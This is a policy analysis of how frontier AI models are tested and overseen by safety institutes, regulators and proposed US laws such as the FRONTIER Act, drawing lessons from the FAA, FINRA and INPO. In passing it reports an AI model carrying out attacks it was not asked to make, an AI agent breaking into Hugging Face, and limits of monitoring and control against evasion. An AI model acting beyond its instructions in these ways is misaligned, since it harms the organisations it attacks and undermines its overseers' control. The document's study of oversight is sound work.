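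In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful during development, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them. An agency that has been deceived is not necessarily captured, but a House of Representatives committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, which comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

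| | The FAA and Boeing | Safety institutes and AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Best knowledge of the product | Boeing | The developer |
| Power to approve | The FAA, which delegated much of the checking | The developer, so most institutes have nothing to delegate |
| Changes after the review | Boeing strengthened MCAS without telling key FAA staff | A developer can keep training a model after an institute has tested a copy |
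| Standard to check against | Detailed airworthiness rules | No agreed standard for a safe model |
| After an accident | Independent investigators, and power to ground the fleet | Mostly the developer and outsiders it invites |

Institutes face the same gap in knowledge and the same danger of a late change. An institute's favourable report on an early version of a model could reassure people about a later version that the institute never tested. A developer could reduce this risk by promising to tell testers about every significant change and to let them repeat the affected tests.

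The FAA's delegation is a poor comparison for Britain and the United States. The FAA handed over part of its legal power and could take it back, whereas UK AISI never had such a power. The EU AI Office is a closer match because it has legal authority but relies on companies' reports on their own models. The FAA's experience suggests that the office should check some of those reports with its own tests, even when they look complete.

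The case also shows that a regulator may not use the legal power it has. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed within months.

Until 1996 the FAA had a duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe, and the US centre now has a similar pair of duties. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote after a fatal crash raised doubts about whether one body could do both.

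### Political control

Political steering of an institute counts as capture only if the industry brought it about, but it can damage independence just as badly. The clearest case is the halt to the US centre's public reports. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the June order into effect. Officials also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

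Companies do not seem to have asked for the halt. OpenAI was telling officials at the time that the centre should keep its power. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. The halt therefore looks more like the result of a contest between parts of the government than a favour to the industry. And if the administration did remove Collin Burns in April because he had worked at Anthropic, the centre lost its director because of a political quarrel with one developer.

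Critics object mainly to secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the administration treats model safety as a security matter needing discretion and secrecy, which overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The centre's informal reporting to the White House adds to the secrecy and may also help companies, since a developer that disliked a finding could complain to the president's staff instead of arguing with the testers.

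Some secrecy is necessary, but UK AISI regularly publishes how often a model succeeded, under what conditions and which safeguards were turned off, without publishing the attack itself. The US centre could do the same, so security does not justify a complete halt to publication.

Those who favour closeness to the White House expect it to bring the centre more influence and money. Britain's experience gives them some support. The government promised UK AISI a further £120 million three months after moving it to the Cabinet Office, though the money may have come for other reasons, such as the summer's incidents. The Prime Minister also saw the institute's Zero Energy results before the public did. Being close to the head of government has not so far stopped the institute from publishing those results or its critical findings on Astra.

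The US centre has not had the same benefits. By November its budget had not grown, and it had not resumed publishing reports. The critics therefore have the stronger argument for now, although a larger budget and a return to regular publication would change that.

UK AISI's freedom to publish also depends on politicians choosing not to interfere. Rost points out that ministers created the institute without legislation and that its mandate changed twice in its first 15 months. British ministers could therefore restrict its reports, much as American officials restricted the centre's, without asking Parliament to change the law.

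## Where is work done twice or not at all, and what formal arrangements have been proposed?

Developers take part in five of the six oversight jobs and lead most of them. Only regulators can impose penalties.

| Job | Companies | Institutes | Regulators | Auditors and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting danger thresholds | Set their own | Advise | The EU and California require companies to set thresholds, as New York will from January 2027 | No role |
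| Testing models | Run most tests | Test by agreement | The AI Office may test, but has announced no test; Chinese officials can question a chatbot before launch | Test by contract or invitation |
| Checking safeguards and promises | Check themselves | Attack safeguards, but rarely check promises | The AI Office reads companies' reports; California can sue over a broken framework | Check by invitation |
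| Deciding on release | Decide | No role | The EU can order a withdrawal; the US Commerce Department has forced one; China can hold up a launch | No role |
| Investigating incidents | Investigate themselves | UK AISI investigated its own; the US centre takes voluntary reports | The European Commission, the FTC and California have made inquiries | Investigate by invitation |
| Imposing penalties | No role | No role | Fines, orders and lawsuits | No role |

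The NSA, which fits none of these columns, designates covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409 but cannot penalise a developer that never asks for a decision.

### Many testers, one model

Testing involves more organisations than any other oversight task. Before an American developer releases a leading model, its own staff test the model's cyber and biological capabilities, and contractors may test them again. UK AISI and the US centre may each run their own tests, and the NSA has a classified cyber benchmark. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice normally also needs an independent external evaluation.

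Each extra tester takes up developer staff time and draws on a small pool of specialists. Outside testers also often need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and each new account with that access gives thieves another way to reach that version.

Some repetition is still worthwhile. A further test is useful if it could change what someone believes or does, perhaps because the tester uses different tasks or has no stake in the result. UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra met this standard because it found that the model carried out attacks it had not been asked to make. Rerunning the same public benchmark on the same version would have added little. Once OpenAI had declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it was also more useful to try again to break the model's safeguards than to confirm its skill again.

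Incident reporting is a clearer case of waste. If an agent broke into a company with offices in Paris, Los Angeles and New York, its developer might have to report to the EU AI Office within five days, New York within 72 hours (from January 2027) and California within 15 days. The US centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA have also asked for reports. The extra reports don't provide an independent check, because the same company writes them all. A common form would save work without removing a safeguard, but the authorities would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

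### What institutes found when they tested together

The joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 shows why replication with different methods can be useful. The American institute gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model solved 46 per cent.

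o1 appeared to be the best hacker of the models compared in the American result, but another model appeared better in the British one. Ten percentage points on 40 challenges is a difference of four challenges, so neither result alone could have settled which model was best.

The international network of institutes has run joint exercises mainly to improve its methods. Its pilot in November 2024 tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. AI graders also varied in reliability when the institutes compared them with human graders, so a country that relied on automatic grading in its own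 language might misjudge a model. A later exercise tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download. They did not test whether a developer would let ten governments examine an unreleased model together, which would be much harder to arrange.

### What nobody checks regularly

Internal deployment is the largest gap. California receives summaries of the risks, and METR and other evaluators see some internal models by invitation, but no public body regularly tests these models or inspects how companies use them.

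Rules based on training compute also miss the abilities a finished model can gain when its developer gives it more computing power to run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that normally requires 10^26 operations in training. If the model can try many answers or reason for longer, 10^24 training operations might be enough, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A developer can more easily afford to run its own models this way internally than most customers can.

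Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found commercial technology in production for 15 of them, so a company that wants to monitor its internal models can do much of it now. Most of the ratings are his own, but a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. A regulator that required monitoring would still need a way to find out whether a company had switched it off. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model and wanted to evade control.

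No outside body has both the skills and the legal power to investigate an incident inside a developer. METR and Redwood Research had the skills when they examined the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set the terms of their visits. The FTC and the European Commission can demand documents but have little experience of reading an AI agent's records. The US government also has no threshold for biological risk to match the NSA's cyber threshold.

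### Four proposals

The main American proposals would give the US centre a basis in law, bring in government-funded research centres, require a safety argument before large training runs, or license private regulators.

| Proposal | Who gets access | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre in law | The centre, still by agreement | Taxpayers | The centre, if officials allow it | Nobody |
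| Federally funded research centres | The centres' cleared staff | Taxpayers | Federal agencies, within the limits of secrecy | Nobody while review is voluntary |
| Safety case before training | A regulator, and perhaps outside reviewers | Mostly the developer | Left to the law that creates the duty | The regulator, by stopping a training run |
| Licensed private regulators | The licensed body | The developer | In the current House bill, the developer publishes a redacted yearly audit | The government |

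#### A legal basis for the US centre

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would protect the centre from abolition by writing it into law. It would also authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times the centre's present budget and probably slightly more than UK AISI's.

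But Congress would still have to approve the funding each year, and the centre would do the same kind of work as before, without the power to require companies to share a model. Supporters can reply that voluntary access has survived a change of president, and that companies have more reason to share a model with testers who are skilled enough to find its faults.

The reply is reasonable on access, but it does not address officials' order to stop publishing evaluations, which they gave for reasons other than money. A legal duty to publish a summary of each completed evaluation within a fixed time would address that problem directly.

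#### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) starts from a weakness in Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run bodies that do long-term research for a government sponsor, as assessors. The candidates are MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their staff would assess a model, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the decision. The government already approves cloud services in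 a similar way through the FedRAMP programme.

These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They also have government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They are better placed in these respects than most private evaluators.

The centres are less independent of the government because the agencies that run the classified process also give them much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its benchmark was flawed. Long sponsorship agreements reduce that pressure, and publishing an unclassified account of disagreements between assessors and agencies would reduce it further.

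An extra assessor also costs money and uses part of the government's 30 days with a model. The Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the centres already exist. The centres would still need people who know how to test frontier models, who are scarce.

The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. Hospitals and power companies currently have no public standard for judging whether they qualify. Publishing the criteria would reveal little about the classified benchmark, so this part could go ahead separately.

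The assessors could not make a developer take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order specifies no consequence for staying out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. A federal buyer could, for example, favor models that had gone through the process.

#### A safety case before a large training run

In 1965, British nuclear regulators formally introduced the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed applying safety cases to frontier AI before training begins.

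Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a case describing the model's expected abilities, the risks, their security and their testing plans. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the largest runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

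Belfield's proposal deals with internal deployment better than a pre-release check does, because the regulator acts before the company has a model to use. One objection is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and Belfield himself points out that developers often discover abilities only after training. To rely less on prediction, a safety case could commit the company to running particular tests during training and stopping if they produce specified results.

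A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and an official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a family of models that has not yet caused a disaster.

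Feakins and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case does gather evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. For the same reason, they object to writing a separate case for each stage. A regulator could meet their objection by requiring a single safety case that the developer updates before training, internal use and release.

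Belfield expected a few companies to train such models only once or twice a year. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI alone worked on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a regulator would have to decide when further training of an existing model required a new approval. Congress would also have to pass a law.

#### Private regulators that compete under supervision

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise them and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

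The argument for this arrangement is that governments have authority but often lack money and technical staff, while companies have the money to pay for such staff. Public officials also would not have to write detailed rules for a technology that changes within months. Trahan similarly said the federal government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try" (quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*).

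Obernolte and Trahan adopted part of the idea in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" for continuous assessment. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, praised the bill for setting one public standard and letting licensed organisations compete to improve the methods for checking compliance.

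Competition could also reward lenient regulators, as it might have under California's SB 813. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid competing agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to prevent this through its licensing rules. An applicant for a verifier's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. A verifier must lose its licence if models it has verified prove not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put their criticism in writing.

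The threat may still come too late. If a lenient verifier allowed a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 95 per cent chance of five years without one. Because the verifier's record would probably show no disasters, the government would have to judge it by its methods, near-misses and other testers' findings, and would need skilled staff of its own to do so. Private regulators could therefore add to the work of the US centre but could not replace it.

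The bill's standard is also vague. A model is acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need a verifier, so the market may be too small for much competition. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report each year on that market and on the verifiers' independence.

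### FINRA and the securities regulator

The best-known American example of supervised self-regulation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It is a private body, but the law requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them, expel them or ban individuals from the business. Members' fees provide most of its money, and its board has more people from outside the industry than from within it.

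The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA closely. It approves and can change FINRA's rules, hears appeals against FINRA's decisions, and can punish FINRA itself. The legal basis is a 1938 law that allowed associations of brokers to police their members under the SEC's supervision.

The SEC used these powers against FINRA's predecessor, NASD, in the 1990s. Economists had noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide, and NASD had failed to police them. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years and to separate its regulatory work from the running of the market. The public regulator was able to discover that the self-regulator had favoured its members and force it to change.

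FINRA works as well as it does because firms cannot leave without giving up their business, and because its inspectors have detailed rules to apply and many trades and complaints to examine. It also has thousands of members, so it can expel one without endangering its income.

Few of these conditions exist in frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum is voluntary and has few members, and no public regulator approves its practices. The public makes no complaints about a risk that arises inside a laboratory. Congress could make membership of a similar AI body compulsory, but it would also have to create a strong supervisor.

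American constitutional law is another reason for a strong supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator that could stop a model might face the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem, because a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours and cannot stop the model itself.

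### INPO and the nuclear regulator

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant is a member. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant, observing work and interviewing employees. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

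INPO keeps its grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the other companies, which puts the heads of badly run plants under pressure from their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first decade or so, Joseph Rees found that each company depended on the others, because a serious accident at one plant might turn the public and the government against them all.

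INPO has no legal power, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants, keeps its own inspectors at them and can shut them down. The two bodies' work combined at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO had criticised for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

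American nuclear plants ran at less than 60 per cent of their capacity on average in 1980 and at about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and serious safety events became rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners had money to gain from reliable plants. The arrangement has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin lining. INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant for years without catching the problem.

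| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must take part | Yes, by law | In practice, yes | No |
| A public regulator stands behind the private body | The SEC | The NRC | The EU has one; the United States and Britain have no equivalent |
| Inspectors have agreed standards | Detailed rules | Long-established operating standards | Few |
| Members compete | Yes | Much less, especially in INPO's early years | Intensely |
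| One member's failure hurts the rest | Somewhat | Severely | Probably, after a disaster |

AI developers most resemble the nuclear utilities that founded INPO in their shared exposure to a disaster. The incidents of 2026 led regulators and investigators to look at the whole industry, including companies that had not broken into Hugging Face. But the utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so an engineer from one could inspect another's control room without learning much that would help her employer win customers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training runs would learn a great deal that could help Google compete, so an AI version of INPO would need permanent inspectors who did not work for any developer.

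INPO's secrecy is also easier to defend because the public can read the NRC's inspection reports. If developers set up a confidential body to inspect one another before the United States had a comparable regulator, outsiders would learn little about the results, and companies that ignored the body would have little to fear.

### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft that covered research funding and education as well as frontier models. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, and licensed auditors would have checked them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills because a single bill might have had to go through eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)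 reported that the Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The FRONTIER Act contains the rules for the most powerful models and went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which has three levels of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
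- A developer that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verifier.

The bill measures both sums over three years. Its sponsors say these limits spare small companies, but a developer that spent enormous amounts and had no product to sell would also escape the stricter duties. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the limits on computing power and money but not lower them. If better methods made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to lower the computing limit.

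Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a new finding. The June order against Claude Fable 5, by contrast, had no fixed end date. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, and breaking an order could cost it $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, though a future administration might argue that an export order served another purpose.

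Anthropic's own draft bill would make a shutdown harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would make an arbitrary shutdown less likely, but a hearing could take too long if the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional orders, which are reviewed later, seem better suited to an emergency.

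Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on the scale that Anthropic's draft requires. Such a power could still be useful, because the test concerns what a model could soon do.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed much stricter control. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Charter fees would pay for a new authority. Her plan would give the government far more access than any other American proposal, but it would let politicians decide which companies may exist. It is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

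### Federal law and the states

The main dispute over the bills is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but left them free to regulate how the models are used. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in the areas of openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with these areas.

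Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state requirements are costly, particularly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The small-business argument is weak for frontier safety laws, which apply to a few very large companies.

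Opponents reply that Congress has been slower to act than the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Unions and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed the June draft's limits on states. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State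 AI* (2026).

On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, which says the Act would override only weaker state laws. This "floor" would keep stronger state laws in place, but companies might still face different rules in each state. Someone would also have to decide which law is stronger. If a state required a report within one day but accepted less detail than the federal rule, both the state and the federal government could claim that their rule protects the public better.

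Congress also has to coordinate when pre-emption and the federal duties begin. Under the July text, the framework and audit duties would begin a year after the bill became law. If pre-emption began immediately, Californians could lose some of their state-law protection before the federal rules replaced it.

Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues relayed on 1 December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, noted that he still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The new Democratic majorities may prefer Trahan's version, but Trump could veto it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on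 frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's inspection or test in place of its own. The United States and the EU do this for many medicine factories. Each side first examined how well the other's inspectors worked, and the United States finished assessing the EU's national inspectorates in 2019. Inspectors can now spend more time on factories elsewhere.

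A similar agreement for AI might let UK AISI test a model's cyber skills while the US centre, which has access to national laboratories, tested the model's knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons. Each would use the other's results, and the developer would have to prepare only one set of tests on each subject. Belfield went further and proposed an international AI agency that would grow out of the institutes' network and check whether each country's rules met a common standard.

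Governments would first have to trust one another's motives. A European official might doubt a favourable American report on an American model, even if the US centre resumed publishing such reports. A developer may also have replaced the model by the time a foreign government reads the results, whereas a factory inspector can return to the same production line a year later.

Countries also look for different harms, such as threats to fundamental rights in the EU and political content in China. An agreement could therefore begin with a narrow subject such as hacking skills and use the network's guidance on methods and logs. It could also let each government run its own test if it doubted a result. The EU AI Office could start without a treaty by treating a UK AISI report as evidence when deciding which models to examine itself.
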